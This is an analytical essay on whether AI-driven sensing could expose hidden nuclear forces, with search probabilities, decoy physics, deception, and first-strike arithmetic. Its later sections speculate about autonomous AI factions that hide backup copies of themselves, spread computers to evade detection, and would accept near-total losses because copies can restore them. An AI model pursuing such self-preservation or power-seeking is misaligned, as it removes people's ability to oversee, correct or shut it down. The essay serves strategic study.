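Meanwhile the defender would be searching for the hunters. In the earlier example of two competing searches, a hunter had a one in four chance of detecting its target before the defender detected the hunter. If five hunters each pursue a different missile submarine, and their chances of success are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about one in a thousand.

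Finding the missile submarine first does not make the hunter safe, because the missile submarine can lead it past the defender's sensors. The CIA called this "delousing" during the Cold War. It works even if the missile submarine's crew does not know that anyone is following. The defender can also use methods that are unavailable to a hunter, which has to do everything quietly. The defender's sensors don't have to stay hidden, so they can use powerful active sonar. The defender can also send aircraft after each contact and lay minefields that it controls from shore.

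These odds change if the hunters are cheap. If ten expendable drones pursue each submarine, and each drone has a one in four chance of finding it before being found, at least one drone succeeds 94% of the time. The chance of finding all five submarines rises to 75%. The defender would notice drones flooding its waters, and a drone that found a submarine would still have to report it. But Stefanick's argument is strongest for hunters too valuable to lose, and that description fits today's attack submarines better than the machines a mature industry could make.

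Bastions are also vulnerable because the enemy knows roughly where to look, and many are shallow, which makes wakes easier to detect from above. According to pimpale, the United States would know which seas to search but would face Chinese ships and aircraft there, while China would meet less resistance in the open ocean but would have to search a much larger area. pimpale does not know which would be easier.

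The open ocean gives American submarines a large margin of safety today. Stefanick notes that their patrol areas are about ten times as large as the bastions, so the same hunt would take about five years instead of 180 days. This still assumes a detection range of 10 kilometres. The earlier sonar example gave a range of 100 metres for the quietest American submarines, and at that range the hunt would take about 500 years.

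### The networks under construction

China has gone furthest in describing a complete system. Asia Times reports that the country's "Transparent Ocean" network has five layers: satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data centre that combines their reports. Chinese and Russian forces practised sharing data on the sea and air during an exercise near Vladivostok in 2025. Stefanick cites a plan, revealed in 2017, to spend about 300 million dollars over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

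The Chinese articles that put enemy submarines' chance of survival at 5% may have had official approval. Black and Kaushal, the analysts who doubted that figure, say the articles do not show that China has developed and tested the necessary sensors, processing centres and communication links. They read the claim mainly as a message that China intends to close its nearby waters to foreign submarines.

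Even if the figure were correct, it would not be enough for a disarming strike. If each of ten submarines had an independent 5% chance of surviving, there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. The network would also cover the seas near China, while American missile submarines can patrol elsewhere in the Pacific and in the Atlantic. The network would be a greater danger to the attack submarines that might hunt China's own missile submarines.

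Horowitz (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission, took China's ambitions seriously but expected the challenge to grow mainly in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait. Over 10 to 15 years, he said, China could lead in fielding new undersea systems, because it has more industrial capacity than the United States and is more willing to deploy imperfect equipment. Clark adds that many of the sensors around straits and American operating areas are ordinary commercial products, some nominally for ocean research. SOSUS, by contrast, needed the most advanced military technology of its time.

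Russia appears to be building its own network, called Harmony, which combines active and passive sonar on the seabed. Submarines can lay some of its components where the navy needs them. Stefanick reports that part of one Russian sonar system lies up to 160 kilometres offshore.

Britain announced a similar project in November 2026. The government will invest £90 million in a network of underwater sensors, uncrewed vessels and AI analysis in the North Atlantic, according to *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026). The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity will help develop and run the network under the Royal Navy's direction, and the government expects it to start operating in 2027. The network should give British warships and attack submarines earlier warning of Russian submarines.

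Atlantic Net costs roughly a thousandth as much as the hypothetical 100-billion-dollar ocean network described earlier, so it is unlikely to make the Atlantic transparent. It is the first phase of a larger programme, Atlantic Bastion, which is also meant to help protect Britain's nuclear deterrent. This fits Stefanick's prediction that navies will use such networks for protection first. But a network that detects Russian attack submarines near Britain would also detect any Russian missile submarine within range, so the same equipment can be used both to protect British missile submarines and to hunt Russian ones.

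### Twenty years or the physical limit, parity or a lead

Some forecasts that seem to conflict cover different periods. Stefanick argues that missile submarines will be safe for "the next 20 years and beyond", but his detailed arguments concern the first 20. Bradbury and colleagues looked about five years further, to 2050. Submarines could be safe in 2045 and exposed in 2050 without contradicting either forecast. A Hoover Institution chapter suggests that new technologies might revolutionise submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, which overlaps with much of Stefanick's 20 years. But it also predicts that the contest between submarines and their hunters will continue for decades.

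Other disagreements are real. Stupples and Stefanick disagree about the 2030s. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades, which extend well into the period Bradbury and colleagues considered. For the nearer dates, the sceptics have better evidence because they examine how detection would work against a slow, deep submarine, while Stupples mostly describes how the parts of a network would fit together. The sceptics' evidence is weaker for later dates because it is largely about what present sensors cannot do.

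The Brookings report's summary mixes the two kinds of claim when it says that the laws of physics "for now" make the seas far from transparent. Seawater's absorption of light and radio waves will always limit a search, but the price of hydrophones and the endurance of drones limit it only for now.

The other major disagreement is about whether one side gets far ahead. Stefanick assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors in parallel, so each can use new technology to protect its submarines while its rivals learn to hunt them. pimpale grants that he may be right in that case, but expects AI to give one country a technological lead of many years. A country that suddenly had the sensors of 2050 could hunt submarines built for the 2030s, and the country that owned them might not know what it needed to hide.

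The owner could respond faster than pimpale's timelines suggest. pimpale compares two to four years for sensors with five to seven for submarines, but the owner could operate its existing submarines deeper and more slowly, keep more of them at sea or lay more sensors around its bastions. pimpale estimates that a country could protect its mobile land missiles within a few months with simple measures, such as covering roads with metal mesh. The danger is greatest if the attacker builds its sensors secretly, because the defender would not know to respond.

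Two technologically mature rivals would have no such lead over each other, so Stefanick's assumption fits them better than pimpale's, although his 20-year horizon does not. Both could fill the sea with cheap sensors and drones. In a bastion, the defender would still have the advantage of cables, aircraft and short supply lines. In the open ocean, neither side would have these advantages, and a fleet's safety would depend on whether the seeker could build and replace its machines more cheaply than the hider could destroy or mislead them.

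## Decoys and deception when both sides use AI

Misleading a seeker's machines may be cheaper than destroying them. Concealment stops the seeker from detecting a weapon, by weakening the weapon's signature or hiding it in noise. Deception lets the seeker detect something but leads it to the wrong conclusion, which is possible because "visibility is not the same as understanding" (earlier work quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2025).

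A deceiver relies on the enemy's sensors working. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls that his first task one night in January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call. He knew Russian forces were listening; otherwise the call would have been pointless. Similarly, decoy submarines are useless until the enemy can detect submarines. Whales and asteroids already cause false alarms, but a decoy's owner can keep improving it.

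### Geist's argument

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that AI may help hiders more than finders. Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, developed the case in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

He starts from the fact that the hider knows the truth and can measure its own weapons with every kind of sensor, while the seeker works from partial data that may be false. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, adds that the hider can test countermeasures in its own simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing the results. This advantage would remain at technological maturity. But the hider may not know what sensors the seeker has or how the seeker's software works. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, found many ways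 of hiding objects from military AI infeasible, partly because they require so much knowledge.

Geist and Blumenthal also expect AI to make deception routine. In the past, planners improvised it, and commanders hesitated to spend resources on a trick that might fail. Even so, British planners in the Second World War improvised a deception that convinced the Germans that the Allies would land at the Pas-de-Calais instead of in Normandy. AI could systematize deception with a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each learns from the other's results. The method already produces photographs of people who don't exist, and it could also fake the sensor signatures of weapons.

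However, the program that makes the fakes improves by learning which ones failed. A hider can train it against copies of its own sensors, but seldom finds out how the enemy's software classified the fakes. For seekers, *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) describes RAID, a programme begun in 2004 to detect likely deceptions in battlefield information. Detection software needs genuine examples to compare with the fakes, and Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a hider could spoil those examples by adding artificial flaws to its real signals.

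Another premise is that more data does not help a seeker who cannot tell which data to trust. Lin explains that the seeker needs a theory of what to ignore, but any data used to build that theory may also be false. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) report that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed junk data into an opponent's systems. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) warns that reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data a military strategy.

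AI can also mislead its users without an enemy's help. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military had begun to plan a response.

This premise is strongest for intercepted messages and for data that passes through networks the enemy can enter. It is weaker for a seeker's own hydrophone or telescope. If the link to the sensor is secure, the hider can change the reading only by changing the sound or heat that reaches the sensor, and physics limits how easily it can do that.

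To form a single picture, the seeker has to decide which readings from different sensors belong to the same object. Two sensors with 20 contacts each allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairings, but a known method finds the best one quickly. With three or more sensors the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method quickly finds the best answer in every case. A hider can try to create cases that are hard to solve.

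Lin sees two ways around this. The result concerns the worst cases, which a seeker might never meet. An approximate answer may also be good enough and often takes far less computing, though it can be badly wrong if its assumptions are false. In the open ocean both points favour the seeker. Ten submarines scattered over 10 million square kilometres are about 1,000 kilometres apart, so the problem splits into ten easy ones unless the hider deploys a great many decoys. A lack of information is harder to overcome than a lack of computing power, because no program can tell a false track from the real one if the two match in everything the sensors measure.

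Geist and Blumenthal call an automated deception planner built on these ideas a "fog of war machine". It could combine decoys, fake signals and real equipment into a scene that makes no sense to either people or software. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, says Geist calls the aim "engineered multistability", meaning that the evidence supports several reasonable interpretations and the enemy cannot quickly confirm or refute any of them. Attackers could use such machines too, for example to disguise the submarines they send to hunt missile submarines. Geist and Blumenthal therefore predict a "deception-dominant world" rather than a victory for defenders. In that world, countries would no longer be able to judge whether attack or defence has the advantage.

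### RAND's study of four competitions

The RAND study of four military competitions, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about hiding and finding. Geist is one of its seven authors, so the study extends his argument rather than independently confirming it.

Burdette and his co-authors describe their study as a preliminary assessment. They divide warfare into separate contests and ask how each would change if human brainpower no longer limited it. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study finds that AI will not lift the fog of war and might thicken it. A "fog of war machine" could direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, time troop movements for gaps between satellite passes, generate fake radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add confusion. The seeker would then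 face an NP-hard problem, and even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it did not have. The study recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to deceive adversaries and to field large numbers of weapons.

Several of these methods suit armies better than missile submarines, which send almost no radio messages on patrol and are out of satellites' sight. The study's point about missing information applies everywhere, but the study does not show that a hider can always keep that information from the seeker.

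Deceivers owe some of their current advantage to immature software. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* calls AI excellent at finding things in clutter but easy to fool, and sums up its military use in the short to medium term as "find and fool". Better engineering could make the software harder to fool, and a decoy would have to be physically convincing to work against perfect software.

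### What a decoy has to copy

A decoy has to reproduce every signature that the seeker can measure from where its sensors are. For a quiet submarine, the main signature is sound. A loudspeaker that turns only 1% of its electricity into sound could match the 120-decibel submarine in the sonar example using less than a milliwatt of electrical power.

Moving takes much more energy. By a rough calculation, a torpedo-shaped decoy seven metres long and half a metre wide needs about 500 watts to travel at five knots. Half a tonne of today's batteries would power it for about eight days at that speed, or about two months at half the speed, which is close to the length of a patrol.

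Other signatures make the decoy more expensive:

- To match a magnetic moment of one million A·m², it could carry about one cubic metre of the strongest permanent magnets, weighing 7.5 tonnes. This would need no power.
- To fool active sonar, it has to return an echo of the right length. A 170-metre hull seen end-on stretches an echo by about 0.23 seconds. A decoy could imitate this by towing a cable with several loudspeakers, though receivers in different directions should hear different echoes.
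- To match the neutrinos, it would need a reactor of the same power. No cheaper source would do, but the seeker would need enormous detectors to notice that they were missing.

In space, how hard a ship is to imitate depends on what it is doing. A coasting ship is easy to imitate because there is no air to slow a light decoy down. Missiles already exploit this by releasing payloads that confuse the defence's sensors, which CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* calls penetration aids. Aftergood (2016), in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*, says a comprehensive missile defence may be impossible partly because it is difficult to pick out warheads in a cloud of decoys and debris. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* reports that the American Physical Society judges that the present American system for intercepting missiles in mid-flight will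 not be reliable within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks. This forecast covers one system and does not establish a physical limit.

The longer a seeker can watch a light decoy, the easier it is to identify. Suppose a 100-kilogram balloon imitates a 100-tonne ship of the same size, ten metres wide. Near the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight pushes the balloon about six metres off course in half an hour, roughly the flight time of a long-range missile. In a week it pushes the balloon about 650 kilometres off course and the ship less than one, enough for a good telescope to tell them apart. A light balloon is therefore a good decoy for a warhead in flight but a poor one for a weapon that waits in space for years, unless its owner adds enough rock to match the weapon's mass.

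A decoy also has to give off as much heat as the ship it imitates. A small heater is enough to imitate an idle weapon that gives off 100 watts, and imitating a ship behind a cold shield takes even less heat. But a decoy for a ship that runs a megawatt of computers has to give off a megawatt too.

Ships under thrust are the hardest to imitate. The power in the exhaust is

*P* = ½*mau*

where *m* is the ship's mass, *a* its acceleration and *u* the speed of the exhaust. A 1,000-tonne ship that accelerates at 0.01 metres per second squared with an exhaust speed of 100 kilometres per second puts 500 megawatts into its exhaust. A 10-tonne decoy with the same acceleration and exhaust speed needs only 5 megawatts, so its exhaust is a hundredth as powerful. A seeker who can estimate *P* from the exhaust's brightness, *u* from its spectrum and *a* from the ship's path can work out the mass, which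 is 2*P*/(*au*).

The light decoy could match both the power and the acceleration by firing most of its exhaust in opposite directions, so that the forces nearly cancel. But it would then use 0.1 kilograms of propellant a second, so even if its entire 10 tonnes were propellant, it would run out in 28 hours. To imitate the ship for longer, it would need nearly the mass and the engine of a real one.

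Decoys therefore suit a retaliatory force best while it waits. Once it launches, its own engines make the real weapons much harder to imitate.

### Ten targets among 200 objects

Suppose a seeker has located 200 objects, of which 10 are missile submarines and 190 are decoys. If it cannot tell them apart, it must attack all 200 to be sure of hitting all ten submarines. With only 50 weapons, it would hit two or three submarines on average, and its chance of hitting all ten would be about one in two million, even if every weapon worked.

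If the seeker has a test that rejects 95% of decoys and never rejects a submarine, about 10 decoys pass, and the seeker needs to attack only about 20 objects. The hider would need 3,800 decoys instead of 190 to restore the original protection.

A real test would also reject some submarines. If it rejects 5% of them, the chance that all ten pass is 60%. To raise that chance to 99%, the seeker has to make the test lenient enough to pass each submarine 99.9% of the time, and many more decoys then pass too. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that multiple tests are equally good, independent and combined into one score.

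| Test | Decoys rejected | Objects to attack | Chance that they include all ten submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 | 100% |
| One, strict | 95% | 19 | 60% |
| One, lenient | 58% | 90 | 99% |
| Two, lenient | 94% | 21 | 99% |
| Four, lenient | 99.98% | 10 | 99% |

The hider needs about 3,200 decoys to leave the seeker with 190 false targets if the seeker uses two tests, and about 790,000 if it uses four. At a million dollars per decoy, the cost rises from about 3 billion dollars to 790 billion, far more than the 100 billion assumed earlier for the submarine fleet. The hider would do better to improve its decoys than to build more. If it halves the measured difference between a decoy and a submarine, the seeker needs four times as many tests to distinguish them as reliably.

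### What the seeker can do about decoys

The seeker benefits most from sensors that measure different things. A hydrophone and a magnetometer are likely to make independent errors, so a decoy that sounds right may still have the wrong magnetic field. Repeating one measurement does not help against a decoy that copies the measured signature perfectly.

Watching for longer also helps because a decoy has to keep imitating the real object. Its batteries run down, sunlight moves it off course, or it fails to react as a crew would. The seeker loses this benefit if it loses track of the object. When a submarine and a decoy pass close to each other during a gap in observation, the seeker may no longer know which is which. It therefore has to follow every object it has not ruled out, up to all 200, whereas without decoys it would follow only ten.

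The seeker can also send a drone to look. If 200 objects are spread evenly over 10 million square kilometres, they are about 220 kilometres apart, and a drone travelling at ten knots covers that distance in 12 hours. A camera or short-range sonar would expose a torpedo-sized decoy at once from ten metres away. The hider can destroy the drones or release new decoys after they leave, so the outcome depends on whether a drone costs more than the decoys it exposes. In the outer solar system, inspection takes years, and the seeker may have to send a probe to every suspicious rock.

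The possibility of a check can weaken a deceiver. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) models a computer network whose owner plants fake passwords that expose any intruder who uses them. If checking a password is neither very easy nor very hard, the owner may have to reduce the share of fakes among the passwords that intruders are willing to use, even if no intruder ever checks. This applies only partly to a disarming first strike, which has to hit nearly every weapon. The attacker therefore needs much greater confidence in its tests than an intruder, who may need only one genuine password.

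Even close inspection may not show whether a submarine carries missiles. Steel and a few metres of water absorb nearly all the radiation from a warhead, so a submarine with empty launch tubes could pass as a loaded one. In the late 1970s the United States planned to do something similar on land by moving 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters to attack. A decoy submarine this convincing costs nearly as much as a real missile submarine without its missiles, so its owner might do better to load it with missiles.

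## What each outcome means for deterrence between AI factions

Deterrence works if an attacker expects to lose more from the weapons it misses than it gains from a successful attack, so a force can deter without perfect concealment. How well the force must hide depends on how much harm each surviving weapon would do.

### When a first strike pays

Suppose a defender has *n* hidden forces and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) of them survive. If each survivor inflicts a loss *L* on the attacker, and disarming the rival is worth a gain *G*, a first strike pays on average when

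*G* > *n*(1 − *p*)*L*

The table gives the value that *p* has to exceed.

| Loss from each survivor | One hidden force | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the gain | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Equal to the gain | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| A tenth of the gain | Pays at any *p* | 0 | 0.9 |

Here *p* covers all of the seeker's tasks, from detecting a submarine to hitting it. Missile defence lowers *L* instead. If it stops nine-tenths of the missiles that a surviving submarine fires, *L* may fall from ten times the gain to equal the gain. An attacker facing ten submarines then needs a *p* of 0.9 instead of 0.99. Missile defence can therefore make a first strike worthwhile even if it could never stop a full attack.

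The condition uses averages, so it doesn't depend on whether the attacker's successes are independent. A sensor with a 90% chance of finding all ten submarines and a 10% chance of finding none still misses one on average. Independence matters only to an attacker who cannot accept a single survivor.

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether attackers think like that. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said most academics believe that a country gains little by destroying 90% of its enemy's weapons, because the rest could still devastate it. American policy, he said, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 against ten forces, the average number of survivors falls from five to one, but the chance that at least one survives falls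 only from 99.9% to 65%. Supporters of damage limitation would consider this a large improvement for the attacker, but most academics would not.

An attacker may also fear that its rival will strike first if it waits. Suppose *L* is 10*G* and *p* is 0.95. An attacker that struck ten forces would then lose 5*G* on average, which is more than it would gain. But if the rival attacked first with all ten forces, the loss would be 100*G*. Striking first is therefore the better choice once the attacker thinks the chance of such an attack is above 4%. Schelling describes this mutual fear in his example of the gunfighters. Better concealment reduces it. If *p* were 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 49% before striking first was the better choice.

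### Four combinations of hiding and finding

The table shows what each of four situations means for deterrence. Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands.

| Situation | First strikes | Launch on warning | Arms building | Checking agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can hide | Do not pay | Unnecessary | Little need, but secrecy invites overestimates | Hard |
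| Neither can hide | May pay for whoever moves first | Tempting for both | A race in numbers and defences | Easy |
| Only one can hide | May pay for the side that hides | Tempting for the exposed side | Urgent for the exposed side | Possible for one side's weapons only |
| Neither knows | A gamble | Tempting for both | Both build in case | Hard, with false accusations |

When both sides can hide, neither has to react in haste to a warning, as Schelling argued, or build more weapons just because its rival does. But neither can count the other's forces. In the late 1950s, for example, American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

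Secrecy also makes agreements hard to check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) takes the nuclear test talks of early 1963 as a warning for agreements on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from natural events at a distance.

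However, catching a cheat takes much weaker sensors than disarming a rival. An inspector needs to find only one forbidden weapon, while an attacker needs to find nearly all of them. Suppose a year of searching finds each hidden weapon with a probability of 10%, which is useless for a first strike. If a rival secretly built 30 extra weapons, the inspector would still have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Two rivals could therefore have both forces that are safe from attack and an agreement that they can check, though no one in this debate makes this inference.

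Arms control works only if the inspector can recognise a forbidden weapon. If a treaty allows ten hidden submarines, finding one doesn't prove a violation. The easiest solution is to count weapons before they hide. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile submarines in this way, because satellites could watch the shipyards that built them. In space, a rival could count weapons as they left their factories or fired their engines, but a faction with a secret factory inside an asteroid could avoid that count.

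When neither side can hide, each can verify how many weapons the other has and see it prepare for war. Rivals can then agree on forces that are too large or too well protected for either to destroy. A weapon can be hard to destroy even when its location is known. Missile silos have been in known locations for decades, and their owners rely on thick concrete, large numbers of missiles and launch on warning.

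Launch on warning protects visible weapons only if their owner has time to launch them. Most land-based missiles take up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Haste also makes accidents more likely. If a convincing false alarm came once every ten years, and leaders had a 1% chance of acting on each one, the chance of an accidental war would be nearly 10% per century.

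Distance would make visible forces in space safer. A weapon travelling at 100 kilometres per second takes 17 days to cross one astronomical unit, so its target would have more than two weeks to check whether the attack is real. A laser gives no warning, because the light that reveals the attack arrives with the beam. Visible forces in space would therefore be stable only beyond the range at which a laser can destroy them.

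Visible rivals would also compete on cost. In an example from Pimpale, stopping a $1 million missile costs $10 million, and AI that automated engineering might cut that to $100,000. But if both sides had such AI, missiles would become cheaper too, so equal progress would change the outcome only if it helped missile defense more than missiles, or the reverse.

### When only one side can hide

Pimpale warns that a large lead in AI could let one country find its rival's forces while its own stayed hidden. He also thinks more accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce deaths in a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral restraint that has helped prevent nuclear war.

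The exposed country can build more weapons, but this costs it more than countering them costs its rival. It can try to slow the leader's AI by disrupting supplies, corrupting training data or sabotaging training, but only before the leader is overwhelmingly ahead. It can also offer a treaty, though Pimpale expects the leader to refuse because only the lagging side would gain.

That may underrate what the leader would gain. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened countries to let more people order a launch, or to install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. A weak country might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Suppose such measures create a 1% chance each year that ten weapons fire by mistake, each costing the leader 10*G*. The expected loss is *G* a year, which would cancel the leader's gain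 from a successful strike within about a year. This supports Schelling's doubt about whether a country should want to be the only one with safe submarines.

A one-sided advantage could appear faster than navies can respond. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of normal progress. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last one's first patrol, sensors would be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of its service. This assumes that progress continues at that rate. If sensors reached a physical limit after ten years' worth of normal progress, AI would only make them reach it sooner.

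The exposed side may also not notice that it is exposed. Winter-Levy writes that a rival can see and respond to a country filling an ocean with sensors, but that better analysis of data the country already collects leaves no visible trace.

### When neither side knows

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two possible effects if deception becomes as dominant as Edward Geist predicts. Chronic uncertainty may drive arms races and aggressive spying, or it may discourage first strikes because no attacker can trust its information.

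The first-strike condition suggests that both would happen together. Suppose an attacker's system appears to give a *p* of 0.995 against ten forces, but the true figure is 0.5 if the enemy has fooled the system. With *L* at 10*G*, a strike is worthwhile only if the attacker is about 99% sure that the enemy has not fooled the system. A defender, by contrast, may build more weapons or shorten its reaction time if there is even a small chance that a rival has found its submarines. Pimpale expects countries to react this way to the mere belief that AI might expose them, before anyone has built the necessary sensors.

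Uncertainty therefore discourages a calculated attack more than it discourages preparations for one. Those preparations can frighten the other side into the kind of attack that needs only a 4% suspicion. Forces are much safer when they are hard to find and their owner knows it than when no one is sure whether they can be found.

### Whether deterrence survives AI or only buys time

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In their interview, recorded in November 2025, they consider three ways to defeat deterrence. A country could destroy all of its rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", cut the links that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop the retaliation. They expect AI to help with each but not to make any of them reliable.

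They argue that defenders can respond with simple technology. Mobile launchers can drive faster, for example, which forces an attacker to search a larger area. Because the attacker has to defeat submarines, launchers and silos at the same time, a defender with worse AI only has to add enough doubt about whether an attack would succeed.

Better sensors also don't make every target vulnerable. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, even though the enemy knows where they are. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way to reach the command network, and the hardest to assess. An attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, risking discovery, and a country that found the intrusion might take it as the start of a war.

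Defences face a similar problem of scale. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other kinds of attack, such as nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

Their most important objection is that nobody can test a first strike. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons, and launch hundreds of warheads on that basis. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to public opinion and leaders' reluctance to start another war.

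They expect countries to spend heavily to protect their forces, trust each other less and take more risks. Faster launchers are more likely to crash, and giving junior officers authority to launch adds people who could make a mistake. They make an exception for very rapid progress. If AI gives one country an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt, a dangerous period follows, though the attacker would still need time to test equipment and change its plans.

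Some of these restraints would be weaker for AI factions. An AI system acting for itself might not care about public opinion or lose years to bureaucracy. Testing would still be a problem, because a faction could practise against its own submarines, as the US Navy did in the Cold War, but not against decoys that its enemy had kept secret.

The 2026 essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that a first strike would be too uncertain to attempt on its own, even with a large technological lead, but disagrees about what happens afterwards. It argues that deterrence mainly buys time for a country to build new ways to retaliate, and that only a country with strong AI can use that time well.

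The essay also describes a slower way to overcome deterrence. The leading faction could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, while propaganda and deniable attacks weakened its rival. But nobody knows which demand will provoke retaliation, because a leader may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor insult. AI might help the leading faction predict or influence the rival's decisions, but according to the essay, a leader with good AI advisers would probably resist much of this persuasion.

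The essay, like Pimpale, considers combining methods that would fail alone, such as a strike on command posts and a limited missile defence. This fits the first-strike condition, where the effects of a modest improvement in *p* and a modest reduction in *L* multiply. But missile defence is expensive. By the essay's figures, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because only a few would be close enough at any moment. Building such a system would take at least three years, during which the rival could respond.

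The essay therefore reaches different conclusions for different countries:

- China could probably protect itself despite having only about 600 warheads, because it has its own AI industry. Each year of uncertainty would give it time to improve its forces, until innovation slowed down.
- Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay expects its economy and armed forces to become obsolete unless another country helps.
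- Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on trade, so a leader could disarm or pressure them more easily.

Both sides cite history to support their views of economic power. The essay notes that the Soviet Union collapsed under the strain of an arms race without losing a war. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make it give up what it values most. These examples are compatible, because nuclear weapons can prevent an invasion but cannot keep an economy or a government working. A country that falls behind may therefore keep its second strike and still lose most of its influence.

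For two factions that reach technological maturity, the essay's argument ends where it predicts success for China. By then, innovation has slowed, neither side can gain more time, and the safety of their weapons depends on what physics and cost allow.

### What an AI faction has to protect

A human government needs to protect its people and enough weapons to retaliate. An AI faction has to protect its weapons, the computers that run its AI, backup copies of that AI, and the links between them. Some of these are much easier to hide than others.

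Running computers are the hardest to hide because they give off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a data centre equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that infrared satellites could identify a working data centre because its temperature stays almost constant day and night. Infrared images probably could not show whether it runs AI or something else.

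Spreading the computers out makes them harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training AI across many small sites, which makes inspections less effective. It adds that whistleblowers and records of who owns each chip could still reveal the project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a country could evade a treaty by putting its computers in the sea. It says it is unclear whether this is feasible at the scale advanced AI requires.

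At Landauer's limit, the 10-megawatt data centre would give off only about three watts of heat for the same computing, though a faction in a contest would probably use the saved power to compute more. Heat reveals how much power a rival uses, so as chips become more efficient, it becomes a poorer guide to how much the rival can compute.

A stored copy of an AI is different because it needs no power and gives off no heat of its own. Nothing about it resembles a weapon either, so a rival would have to learn of it from spies, intercepted messages or records. In general, an attacker could never be sure that it had destroyed every copy. Nobody in this debate works out what that would mean for deterrence, but two consequences seem to follow.

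A surviving copy of an AI is not enough for a second strike, because it cannot do anything until someone gives it computers, electricity and factories, which an attack may have destroyed. Copies protect a faction's existence, but deterrence also requires weapons that work soon after the attack. Limits on large running data centres would also be much easier to verify than an agreement to delete an AI, which would be almost impossible to check.

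A faction could keep its AI in a few places and send orders to its hidden weapons, but an enemy might cut the links. Or it could put an AI on each weapon and let it decide whether to attack, as a British submarine captain may have to after opening the prime minister's letter. An enemy would then have no link to cut, but the faction may be unable to call off a mistaken attack.

Deception makes that choice riskier. A Modern War Institute article warns that false data could damage an AI's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its makers intend. In a war of decoys, each side would feed false data to systems that might control nuclear weapons. The article suggests that nuclear powers might eventually agree to leave such systems alone.

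### Attackers that can restore themselves

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replied that retaliation might not deter an AI much, because its computers could be spread out and copies could replace any AI destroyed in the war. Such an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition.

In the first-strike condition, this lowers *L*. If a human government counts the damage from each of ten surviving forces as ten times the gain, a strike is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.99. If a restorable AI counts the same damage as only a tenth of the gain, a strike is worthwhile at any *p* above zero, so hiding the weapons, however well, would no longer prevent an attack.

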